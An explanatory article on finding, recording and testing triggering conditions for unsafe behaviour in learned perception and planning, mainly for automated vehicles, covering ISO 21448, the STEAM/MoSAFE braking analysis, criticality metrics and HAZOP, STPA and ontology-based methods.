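# Triggering conditions for unsafe behaviour in learned perception and planning: how to find, record and test them

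## What a triggering condition is

A triggering condition is a specific circumstance that exposes a weakness in a working machine and starts it towards dangerous behaviour. The term comes from ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from gaps in a system's specification or limits in its performance, with no part broken. The standard (ISO, 2022) gives the example of a car on a highway whose automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes when nothing is in front of it.

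In ISO's wording, the triggering condition is the circumstance that led the car to misidentify the sign while on a highway. A car can pass many signs without braking, so something besides the sign presumably contributed, such as a bend that put it straight ahead or low sun on its reflective face. The functional insufficiency is the weakness that this circumstance activates, here a perception algorithm that does not distinguish signs from vehicles accurately enough. That weakness was present on every earlier trip but had no effect. Once active, it produces an output insufficiency, which is an inadequate output from one component, in this case the report of a vehicle that does not exist. The hazardous behaviour is the braking, which is an action of the car as a whole. Harm follows only if another vehicle is close behind and its driver cannot stop in time.

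That following vehicle is not part of the trigger. In *STEAM & MoSAFE*, Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) distinguish conditions that reach the system's inputs from conditions under which bad behaviour causes injury. A triggering condition must reach the inputs. Their example of the second kind is road friction, which no camera registers but which affects whether a lapse in braking ends in a crash. Some conditions, such as an obstacle in the lane, are of both kinds.

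### The definition and its notes

Entry 3.30 of the ISO standard defines a triggering condition, roughly, as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with certain kinds of foreseeable misuse. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. A scene includes the weather, the road and other people, and can also include the vehicle's own state, such as its tyre pressure.

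One of the notes to the definition allows for several conditions that build up gradually. For example, dirt may collect on a lens for an hour while the sun sinks, and then a pedestrian in dark clothes steps out. Czarnecki and Kuwajima go further and treat the trigger as a combination by default. For a missed object, it includes the object itself and whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

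Another note reserves the phrase "potential triggering condition" for a candidate not yet shown to be able to start the reaction. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, follow this usage when they call rain and far distance potential triggering conditions for a car detector. Usage is not always this strict. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, found that some entries in an earlier team's list of triggers for a lane-keeping system did not seem to meet ISO's definition. A list of difficult circumstances is a good starting point, but its entries are only candidates.

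Foreseeable direct misuse can also be a triggering condition. For example, a driver may supply the trigger by switching on a highway function in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. A driver falling asleep while supervising the car is not a triggering condition, because sleep makes hazardous behaviour harder to control but cannot cause it. ISO calls this indirect misuse. However, a condition that stops a driver-monitoring camera from detecting the sleep is a triggering condition, which explains the second half of the definition.

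ISO's definitions are circular, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out. ISO defines triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies by what they contribute to hazardous behaviour, and its diagrams then explain hazardous behaviour as the result of functional insufficiencies that triggering conditions activate. To avoid this circularity, somebody has to decide first, on other grounds, which vehicle behaviour counts as hazardous. ISO leaves room for this. Its examples of acceptance criteria include physical parameters that mark where a behaviour becomes hazardous, and the braking example leaves the two values blank ("X g for Y seconds").

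Okada and Gallina, in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of External Human Interfaces*, object that ISO wrote the standard from the viewpoint of the vehicle. ISO defines misuse as something users do, a pedestrian is not a user, and the clause on finding triggering conditions does not tell analysts to study how people outside the car interact with it. One of their cases is an automated car that drove away after a police officer had stopped it. This criticism applies more to the guidance on finding triggering conditions than to the definition. An officer's gesture is a condition of a scenario like any other, so the definition covers it, and ISO's introduction includes misuse by "other road participants" in the standard's scope. But an analyst who followed the clause exactly could miss the gesture.

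### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the usual numbering:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The road-sign scenario starts in Area 3. It moves to Area 2 after the first unexplained braking and the investigation that follows, and to Area 1 after a repair that works. In Area 2, where the hazardous scenarios are known, developers can evaluate their risk explicitly and change the system where the risk is too high. In Area 3, where the hazardous scenarios are unknown, developers have to show by statistics-based testing that the remaining risk is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic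 using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains. A small Area 3 on a diagram does not necessarily mean the risk is low, because the area's size represents the number of scenarios, while the risk also depends on how often each one occurs and how bad the harm is.

### What changes when components are learned

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. The most familiar example is the object detector, which takes a camera image or a lidar scan (lidar measures distance with laser light) and outputs a box for each object it detects. Each box usually comes with a label and a confidence, which is the model's estimate of how likely the output is to be right. In the system that Patel and Jung describe, the motion planner acts on these boxes, so a box where there is no object can make the car brake or steer unnecessarily.

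A learned planner chooses what the machine does next. In a car, it may turn a description of the surrounding traffic into a path and a speed. In a household robot, it may be a language model that takes an instruction and a camera image and outputs the next step.

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements. The causal chain still applies, but often there is no intermediate list of detected objects for an engineer to check. If the robot knocks over a glass, it can be hard to tell whether the error began in interpreting the scene or in choosing the movement.

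Safety analysts have long relied on inspecting written rules, which a trained network does not have. Conrad and Schildbach's trajectory planner is not learned. It computes its path by numerical optimisation, and they could list what it relies on: an accurate map, a reliable prediction for every nearby object over the next six seconds, a road friction coefficient between 0.15 and 1.2, and no trailer. An analyst can ask what happens when each item on that list is false. A trained network comes with no such list. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes models with up to trillions of interacting parameters, which are too complex for people to follow directly and whose output can change significantly when the input varies slightly. A condition may therefore trigger an error in one image but not in another that looks the same to a person.

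The training data also serve as part of the specification. Nolte and colleagues describe a case where a car approaches a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The specification doesn't mention hidden areas that may contain people, and the car stays in its lane, travelling too fast to slow down in time. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in the hidden area. One remedy is to add hidden areas to the specification. If perception and decision-making are learned, the training data must also contain labelled hidden areas.

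They also argue more broadly that people blame AI for difficulties that come from the open world. They are right about the hidden pedestrian, because a rule-based car with the same gap in its specification would also be unsafe in that situation. The argument is weaker for the road sign, because that failure may come from regularities in the training images that no specification mentioned.

Retraining can also change which conditions trigger unsafe behaviour. Patel and Jung train several networks of one design from different random seeds and use their disagreement about the position and size of a car as a measure of uncertainty. The method relies on the fact that training the same design twice can produce different detectors. A test result for a triggering condition therefore applies only to the trained version that was tested. The next version may have lost the old weakness and gained another,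 so a scenario can move from Area 1 back into a hazardous area even if nobody has changed the written specification.

### Four kinds of trouble and where they sit in the chain

Sensing gaps, semantic misreadings, false task premises and low-confidence outputs come up repeatedly with learned perception and planning. Only false task premises describe the world; the other three describe the machine and are easily listed as triggering conditions by mistake.

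| Kind | Example | Place in the chain | Scenario condition to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing gap: the sensors do not deliver the information, or deliver it too degraded to use | Glare washes a pedestrian out of the image | A sensor's insufficiency, already active | Height and direction of the sun, position of the pedestrian |
| Semantic misreading: a wrong interpretation of a scene that the sensors captured well enough | A detector labels a clearly visible sign as a vehicle | Output insufficiency of the detector | Look, position and background of the sign |
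| False task premise: something the task depends on is not true | A robot turns over an "empty" cup that is full | State of the world | The full cup, together with an instruction that presupposes an empty one |
| Low confidence | A detector gives a real car a low score | Output of the detector | Rain, distance, partial cover |

Some entries in a list of triggers describe the state of the machine, such as "camera blinded". Each of these has to be traced to a scene that a tester can reproduce, such as "sun ten degrees above the horizon, straight ahead, pedestrian at the kerb", before anyone can test it or estimate how often it occurs.

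Misreadings include errors about physical state as well as wrong labels. For example, a robot might identify a plate but miss that a glass is resting on it. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot's perception has to estimate physical state, including contact, material properties and which object supports which, and errors in these estimates can create physical risk even when the robot has recognised every object correctly.

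The term "false premise" needs a narrow definition, or it will cover every bad instruction. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots ought to decline, limits the term to instructions that are otherwise executable but presuppose a state of the world that the scene contradicts. It classifies instructions to fetch a cup that is not there, or to lift something too heavy for the arm, separately. The premise can also be false while the goal is acceptable. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of robot planners, separates whether a goal is acceptable from the conditions under which a robot can safely pursue it, and its possible responses include asking a question and proceeding with added safeguards. The full cup is harmless by itself, but it becomes a triggering condition when the robot's planner has no adequate check for it and the robot pours hot coffee over somebody's hand.

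Low confidence is the easiest of the four to misclassify, because it is already expressed as a number. A detection can be correct despite a low score or wrong despite a high one. Low confidence can also cause problems itself. Patel and Jung's detector discards boxes whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so when it discards a correct box, the planner receives no detection for a real car.

One kind can also lead to another. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) considers a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only inside its operational design domain, the conditions its makers specified for its use. If perception wrongly reports that the lane markings and the shape of the road are suitable, the function switches on and the driver lets go while the car still needs manual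 steering. Here a misreading leads to a false premise, and the trigger is whatever about the road caused the misreading.

### Where the boundaries run

ISO covers component faults in a separate standard, ISO 26262, and attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities in ISO/SAE 21434. Faults can be hard to distinguish from triggering conditions because both can produce the same bad image. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies problems with outward-facing sensors by root cause. A photodetector that has lost sensitivity is a hardware failure under ISO 26262, while fog that scatters the beam of a healthy sensor is a triggering condition under ISO 21448. Some cases involve both, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside, and miscalibration through ageing can count as either.

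*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study that searched systematically for triggers, found a possible link to triggering conditions in only 55 of 103 causal scenarios. The rest mainly concerned faults and failures in control units and communication networks.

A function can be rated low-risk under ISO 26262 and still be hazardous. Abbaspour and colleagues used that standard to analyse unintended activation of the hands-off function and assigned it the lowest class, which carries no special safety requirements. Their ISO 21448 analysis of the same function found a hazard that could cause severe injury and needed further assessment. An ISO 26262 analysis looks for deviations from the intended functionality, which is assumed to be safe, so it misses hazards in the intended functionality itself.

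The 2022 edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is still the published one. The second edition, which will replace it, entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. Both editions cover only series-production road vehicles. Developers of warehouse or household robots can sensibly borrow the standard's terms, but they cannot claim compliance with it.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024, is a companion document for AI in road vehicles. It adds a cause-and-effect chain for AI systems, a method for deriving their safety requirements, a dataset life cycle with its own safety analysis, and guidance on assurance arguments. It covers output insufficiencies of AI elements as well as their systematic errors and random hardware errors, so its scope overlaps with both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262. ISO marked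 it for revision on 10 February 2026 but has abandoned the proposed Part 1 and, on 16 March, dropped the proposed Part 2, so the 2024 text is still the one to use. Nolte and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes a completed safety analysis of the whole vehicle and gives little help in connecting that analysis to the performance figures of a trained model.

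## Working out which errors are dangerous

The whole-vehicle analysis that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes starts from hazardous behaviour and works back to the component errors that could cause it.

Analysts who work in the opposite order, collecting every error and then looking for its cause, will never finish. A detector that runs ten times a second runs 36,000 times an hour, and most of its errors do no harm because a later frame corrects them. Their causes are also hard to establish. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that a detector may miss an object because of its surroundings, or because of image noise that nobody can put into words. Proving that one circumstance was responsible may require a second image that differs only in that circumstance, which is often impossible to make.

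Their alternative has two parts. STEAM (the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) describes how errors lead to harm. MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is a procedure for applying that description to a particular design.

### Errors as patterns over time

STEAM refines ISO's chain of cause and effect by replacing single errors with sequences of errors. A hazardous error pattern defines how large a component's errors must be, and how long they must last, to make the vehicle behave hazardously. For example, "the detector misses the stopped car for two seconds in total during the approach" covers both one long gap and several short ones. A hazardous behaviour pattern describes the vehicle's behaviour in the same way, such as "no braking for two seconds in total".

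A detector makes an error when its output differs from what is really there. Prediction and planning have no such ground truth. A prediction is wrong if it leaves out a likely future, such as another car turning, and analysts have to judge a plan against the driving policy they intended.

STEAM also combines the two distinctions between scenario conditions, reaching the inputs and turning the behaviour into harm, which gives four groups. For a camera-equipped car that fails to brake, they look like this:

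| | Turns the lack of braking into harm | Does not affect the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the inputs | An obstacle in the lane | The obstacle's colour |
| Does not reach the inputs | Road friction | Conditions the analyst can ignore |

The left column is enough to work out how bad the behaviour could be, but finding triggering conditions also requires the top row. The obstacle's colour is only a candidate triggering condition, because it may have nothing to do with a particular miss.

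### From guide words to error patterns

MoSAFE starts with an intended behaviour, such as braking for a stationary vehicle. The analyst then uses guide words, a technique from the older method of hazard and operability analysis, to name possible deviations. "No" braking is an interruption, "less" is insufficient braking, and "more" is unintended hard braking, which risks a collision from behind. The same words would work for a robot arm that should stop when a hand comes near.

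The analyst then builds a simple model of the scenario that includes the driving policy and the vehicle's motion. They first run it without errors to check that the intended behaviour is itself safe. Next, they inject the deviation in different amounts and at different times to find the smallest amount that causes a crash.

Finally, the analyst works backwards through the design, finding which inputs to each component would produce its bad output. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, a learned detector passes its detections to a tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame and passes distances to the driving policy. The policy does not brake in any time step when the tracker reports no vehicle. The tracker keeps an object alive for a few frames after its last detection, so it can fill short gaps in the detections, and it never adds new gaps. Nineteen time steps without braking therefore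 require at least 19 missed detections.

The backward reasoning stops at the detector because nobody can work out which of all possible images would make a neural network miss a car. Testers instead have to measure how often the error pattern occurs under different conditions.

### The braking example

A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped car 117.5 m ahead. It should stop 5 m short, which leaves 112.5 m, exactly the distance it needs when braking at a steady 1 m/s². The policy keeps recalculating the braking it requires:

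required braking = speed² ÷ (2 × (distance to the stopped car − 5 m))

After an interruption, the car is closer and faster than planned, so it has to brake harder. It can compensate this way until the required braking exceeds the car's maximum of 8 m/s². The model also includes the pessimistic assumption that the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during an interruption, up to its original speed.

The timing of interruptions strongly affects whether they cause a crash. Two interruptions of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, the first starting 2.6 seconds into the approach, end in a crash at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment has the same result. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that one well-timed interruption can always replace several and cause a faster crash, so the analyst only has to solve for one.

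The shortest interruption that can cause contact lasts 1.97 seconds. Solving the model's equations puts its start late in the approach, when the car has slowed to about 2.5 m/s and is 8.2 m from the stopped car. It then speeds up to 4.5 m/s and covers 6.9 m. The 1.3 m left is just what full braking needs. Longer interruptions allow faster crashes, which fall into the severity classes of ISO 26262, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal):

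| Total interruption | Impact speed at worst | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No crash | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The 3.57-second boundary may be an error in the paper. The same equations reproduce the other boundaries but give about 3.37 seconds for an impact at 10.3 m/s, so anyone reusing the table should recompute this value. The severity classes are conservative because they treat the full impact speed as the change in speed that injures people. In a collision between two cars of equal mass, the actual change is about half the impact speed.

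Without interruptions, the approach lasts 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. Interruptions can cause a crash only if they affect at least 19 steps and occur at a bad moment.

Weak braking is much less dangerous than missing braking. If the car applies only half the required braking throughout, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2 m, which is within the 5 m margin. Because the required braking depends on the square of the speed, the overshoot would be the same if perception underestimated the car's own speed by 29% for the whole approach. An engineer who saw only the component's test results would probably have ranked that error among the most dangerous.

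Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the method on a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. They adjusted the model to that system, including its tracker, which bridges nine missed frames, and predicted that 16 consecutive missed frames would be safe. They then injected misses at the worst moment, 100 times for each length. No runs ended in a collision at 23 missed frames, 17% did at 24, and all did at 27. The prediction was too cautious mainly because the simulated car did not accelerate as hard as the model assumed. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. A search that did not use the model to find the worst moment would have needed far more runs.

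A limit like this applies only to one design in one scenario. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), losing the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway delayed emergency braking and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle was detected again, the controller treated it as a new one and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. An attacker caused these gaps in detection, but the same controller would also have to handle a gap of that length caused by fog.

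### Why average accuracy hides triggering conditions

Suppose that a detector misses the stopped car in 5% of frames, and leave the tracker aside. If each miss is independent of the others, an approach of 150 steps contains 7.5 misses on average. The chance of 19 or more is

P(X ≥ 19) = Σ (k = 19 to 150) C(150, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(150−k) ≈ 0.00019

or about one approach in 5,200. Most of those would still end safely, because the misses would be scattered along the way.

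Now suppose the misses have a cause. In one approach out of 20, the sun is low behind the stopped car and the detector misses the car in every frame, while in the other 19 it detects the car in every frame. The average miss rate is still 5%, but one approach in 20 now exceeds the limit, about 260 times as many as before, and each time the approaching car never brakes.

A detector can be more accurate on average than another and still be more dangerous. Suppose a condition occurs in one approach out of 100 and makes the detector miss half the frames, and the detector misses none otherwise. Its average miss rate is only 0.5%. But nearly all the affected approaches contain 19 or more misses, so it breaks the limit about 50 times as often as a detector with independent misses at a rate of 5%.

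Real misses do tend to persist. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, such as a car's dark paint or fog. *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016) calculated the effect for a robot avoiding obstacles. With a 5% miss rate and 30 images of an obstacle, the chance of missing it in all of them is about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁰ if the misses are independent. In a model where consecutive images tend to give the same result, the chance of a collision was 1.8 × 10⁻³. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) also found, in tests of one car following another, that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection.

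A safety requirement on a detector should therefore limit how often the hazardous pattern occurs. Czarnecki and Kuwajima go further, arguing that developers need not identify triggering conditions if they measure the pattern's rate in each group of conditions and add up the risk. The argument is fair when the aim is to prove safety, and known triggers can still guide the choice of groups. But testers won't give an unsuspected trigger its own group. If they group low sun with all other clear-day conditions and sample few approaches in low sun, they can easily miss its effect. Knowing the trigger also makes the detector easier to repair, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept.

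### Weighing errors by their effect on the plan

A recorded dataset can contain tens of thousands of perception errors, and reviewing every scenario by hand is slow. Several methods automatically rank the errors by how they would affect the vehicle's plan.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, treated planning as a choice between actions, each scored by how well it would turn out. A perception error matters to the extent that it changes the actions' scores relative to one another. They call the part of the error that does this planning-critical and the rest planning-invariant.

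In their example, a car 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road 6 m wide, with a traffic cone at the left edge. Driving on scores 0 if the cone is out of the way and −10 if the car hits it, while an emergency stop always scores −5. Driving on is therefore correct, by a margin of 5. If the detector mistakenly places the cone in front of the car, driving on appears to score −10, so stopping looks better by 5. Placing the cone at the right edge would be a larger error, but it would not change the scores.

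By this measure, missing a distant obstacle can be worse than missing a near one. Li and Yang considered a car travelling at 14 m/s with gentle brakes and a stopping distance of about 30 m. Missing an obstacle at 20 m makes little difference, because the car would hit it anyway. Missing one at 30 m causes a collision that the car could have avoided. A car with stronger brakes stops in about 20 m, so the most dangerous misses occur at different distances. Scores therefore apply only to the planner that produced them, and someone has to verify that planner first.

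Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenarios on which the measures disagreed. They preferred Li and Yang's measure to a standard detection score 82% of the time, and to an earlier measure based on changes in the planned path 61% of the time. During training, the detection score tended to keep rising over 15 passes through the data, but Li and Yang's measure of the effect on planning barely improved after the seventh.

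Li and Yang score one moment at a time, which fits poorly with the finding that duration matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) scores each error over its whole duration and doesn't need a planner. For a missed object, the score is the hardest braking the car would have needed at any point. For a phantom object, it is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by the duration, which gives a loss of speed. In one scene, a phantom that lasted 24 frames and called for braking of 1.46 m/s² scored 17.5 m/s. Another called for 6.4 m/s² but lasted only three frames, and scored 9.5 m/s.

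Across two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for critical errors. Many of the rest were wrongly marked as critical. The researchers' collision check ignores lanes and maps, so about 90% of the missed cars it marked as critical on one dataset were off the vehicle's path. They recommend using the scores to find cases to examine, not to certify safety.

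Testers can also work out where an error would matter before one occurs. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert a hypothetical object at one position after another and record where it would change the planner's action. They built the method to save computing power by running a high-resolution detector only on the parts of the image that matter. It found 41% to 75% of the objects that required braking and that a low-resolution pass had missed, depending on the dataset. The high-resolution detector also missed most of the rest.

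An analyst could use the same map to decide where to look for triggers, but it covers only missing objects. When the car is already braking as hard as it can, adding an object doesn't change its action, so the map is empty even if the car is braking for an object that isn't there. Pham Cong and colleagues therefore also check the detections that the current action depends on.

### Models with no readable intermediate output

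An end-to-end driving model uses one trained network to turn camera images into a planned path. Half of MoSAFE works for such a model. The limit of 1.97 seconds without braking depends on the car's motion and the driving policy, so it holds for any perception system under the same assumptions. The backward step fails because the parts of the network exchange long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, so an analyst cannot set a requirement on them such as "no more than 18 missed cars". Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that decoders can recover some of the information, but not enough to trace how an error travels through the network.

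Some end-to-end models display detected objects alongside the plan, but the plan may not depend on them. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes ParaDrive, a model whose planner runs independently of its additional perception tasks. In such a model, a correct box around a pedestrian does not show that the planner took the pedestrian into account.

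Deleting an object inside the network is the closest substitute for injecting a missed detection. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *CADET* with SparseDrive, which keeps a separate internal entry for each detected road user. They removed one entry at a time, measured how far the planned path moved, and compared the result with a simple estimate of whether that object could physically affect the car. Relevant objects had on average 9.5 times the influence of irrelevant ones. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one. Removing such objects changed the usual measure of planning error by less than 0.1 m, so that measure would not have revealed the problem.

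The method needs a model that represents objects as separate entries, and it can only delete objects that the model has already detected. The relevance estimate gives low scores to stationary objects beside the lane, so it would probably count slowing down for a row of parked cars as a mistake, even where the cars may hide a pedestrian.

*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) searched for meaningful concepts in a model's internal numbers and found that learned correlations with no causal basis often affect the planned path. It calls for more research into what the discovered concepts cause. For now, an analyst of an end-to-end model can say how long the vehicle may go without braking, but has to test the whole system to find the conditions that prevent it from braking.

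## Finding the conditions and writing them down

A limit such as 1.97 seconds without braking defines the error to look for, but not the scenes that produce it. Analysts find candidate scenes by reasoning about the design, searching recorded data or, more recently, asking language models. In *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a thesis with a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz, Wan (2025) still found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically.

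### Guide words applied to perception

Analysts can also apply the guide words for braking deviations to the perception chain. They divide the chain into parts, list each part's properties, and pair every property with every guide word. They then ask what each pair could mean in practice.

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) found and recorded triggering conditions for computer vision in general. They traced the path from the light source through the air to the objects, the camera and the algorithm, and looked for places where information could be lost. They identified seven locations with 52 properties in total, and paired each property with each of 17 guide words to get 884 combinations. For example, applying "more" to a light source's intensity gives overexposure. Applying "no" to an object's texture gives a blank surface, on which a stereo camera cannot match points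 between its two images.

According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, nine experts spent a year producing the 947 entries in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*. The entries vary in quality. One describes a light source in front of the camera, which covers low sun, but another describes a light source moving so fast that relativistic effects appear. Some cells contain only the word "MISSING", and others only refer to another entry.

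A general list like this needs filtering before use. Six experts went through the 947 entries for stereo vision and kept 289. They found only 76 of these in KITTI, a well-known set of road images, so testing on KITTI alone would have missed about three quarters of the relevant difficulties. The stereo algorithms' error rates in the image areas that the experts had marked as difficult were between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. The entries are therefore good candidates for triggering conditions, but this doesn't show that any of them would make a vehicle behave dangerously.

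The method usually considers one deviation at a time, so it tends to miss combinations such as a dirty lens, low sun and dark clothing. Its results also depend heavily on who takes part. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and that the number of combinations grows rapidly when analysts go into too much detail. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) likewise relies on expert knowledge to choose the properties.

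### Working back from unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands that control a machine. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draw a diagram showing what each controller commands. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For each unsafe command, analysts look for causes.

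An automated street sweeper that should stop for pedestrians might give no stop command because its controller treats a pedestrian as a fixed obstacle and steers around them. STPA can lead analysts to this error, but it gives little help in finding what in the scene could cause it. They need to know about cameras and neural networks to identify causes such as a squatting pedestrian or a wet lens. Many of the causes found with STPA are also ordinary faults, as they were in the German search for triggers, which used the same method.

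STPA is better than component-by-component methods at including people and organisations, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents this as STPA's main advantage. The paper also reports a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects using STPA. It says that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

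*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), written for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, is the most detailed public example for driving. Becker, Brewer and Yount used HAZOP and STPA to analyse a generic highway chauffeur, a system that drives on the highway while the driver stays ready to take over. They found four hazards, along with 59 potential triggers related to sensors, algorithms and other system limits and 22 related to foreseeable misuse.

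To prompt ideas, the researchers compiled 210 scenario variables, many of them from a national database of fatal crashes. This led them to a trigger that an engineer thinking only about sensors could easily overlook. Where lane markings are missing, the system may follow a swerving vehicle ahead. But the database reflects decades of crashes in which people were driving, so it is a poor source of conditions that confuse only machines. The study also included no simulation or testing, so all 81 triggers are still candidates.

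### Ontologies and the sweeper trial

An ontology is a structured list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses one ontology for things in the traffic environment and another for the stages of perception.

A triggering condition can be described by its source, the perception stage it affects, and its effect. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the source was a white trailer against a bright sky. It affected feature extraction, where the algorithm picks out edges, shapes and colours, and the effect was that the system failed to detect the trailer.

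The sources fall into three groups. A vehicle must recognise "interactive entities" such as pedestrians and kerbs, and should ignore "disturbing entities" such as leaves and litter. "Environmental modifications" such as rain and sunlight change the whole scene. The ontology also records how these relate to each other. One thing can cover another, wet or light up its surface, be carried by it, or resemble it. A billboard with a picture of a person is an example of resemblance.

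Lidar sensing happens in stages: the sensor emits laser light, which travels through the air, reflects and returns to the sensor. A camera's only sensing stage is receiving light. For both, recognition stages follow, including feature extraction and classification.

The analyst pairs each property of a source with each property of a stage and, assuming the worst case, marks how strongly the source property affects the stage property. For a loose obstacle on the road, a very dark surface gets the strongest negative mark for its effect on the intensity of the reflected laser light, which suggests "a carton made of low-reflective material" as a condition. Finally, the analyst gives each condition two separate scores from 1 to 4, one for how likely the worst case is and one for how critical it would be.

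Xing and colleagues tried this on their own automated road sweeper, which had a front camera for recognising people and two lidars for detecting obstacles and kerbs. Seven sources gave 87 conditions. They chose 20 that they considered typical and tested them on a campus road with real objects:

| Result | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Near-collision, prevented by the safety driver | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 |
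| Hesitant braking for a pedestrian | 5 |
| Unintended behaviour without a hazard | 2 |
| No effect reported | 5 |

Eight of the 20 conditions therefore produced risky behaviour. One of the two near-collisions happened when water droplets covered the lidar. The text attributes the other to a thin rod sticking out from the roadside, but the results list gives the condition number for a cloth over the kerb.

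The trial shows that the method can find conditions that matter on a real vehicle. It does not show that 40% of the other 67 would also be dangerous, because the researchers did not choose the 20 at random. Even if they had, 8 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share from about 19% to 64%. The researchers also did not test 20 conditions from an ordinary brainstorming session for comparison, and these might have done as well on a vehicle with so few safeguards. Because the trial tested only listed conditions, it could not measure how many the list left out.

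Twelve of the 13 camera conditions had some effect, but only three of the seven lidar conditions did. The dark carton, which had the strongest mark in the worked example, is not among the conditions that had an effect. A pedestrian whose legs were hidden behind traffic barrels caused risky behaviour, while one who also wore clothes the same colour as the barrels caused only hesitation, although that case should have been harder. With only one result for each condition, nobody can tell whether the difference was real or due to chance.

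All six wrong classifications also led to the same mistake. The camera failed to recognise a pedestrian, the lidar detected a fixed obstacle, and the sweeper steered around it instead of stopping. A single change to the planner, such as treating every person-sized obstacle as able to move, might therefore prevent the mistake in all six cases.

An ontology can only combine elements that someone has put into it. Xing and colleagues also consider a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical, so for the recognition stage they look for missing or altered features. This approach covers a hidden leg or an unusual posture, but not an accidental regularity in the training images.

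### Learning conditions from recorded data

Recorded data can show conditions that no expert thought of. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) combined expert knowledge and recorded data using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect.

Experts first draw the diagram. In the case study in Adee's thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023), the effect is a vehicle that a lidar-based detector misses, and the suspected causes include occlusion, reflection and weather. Software then learns the probabilities from labelled recordings. One measure of how closely a condition and a miss go together is positive pointwise mutual information:

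PPMI = max(0, log₂ [P(miss and condition) ÷ (P(miss) × P(condition))])

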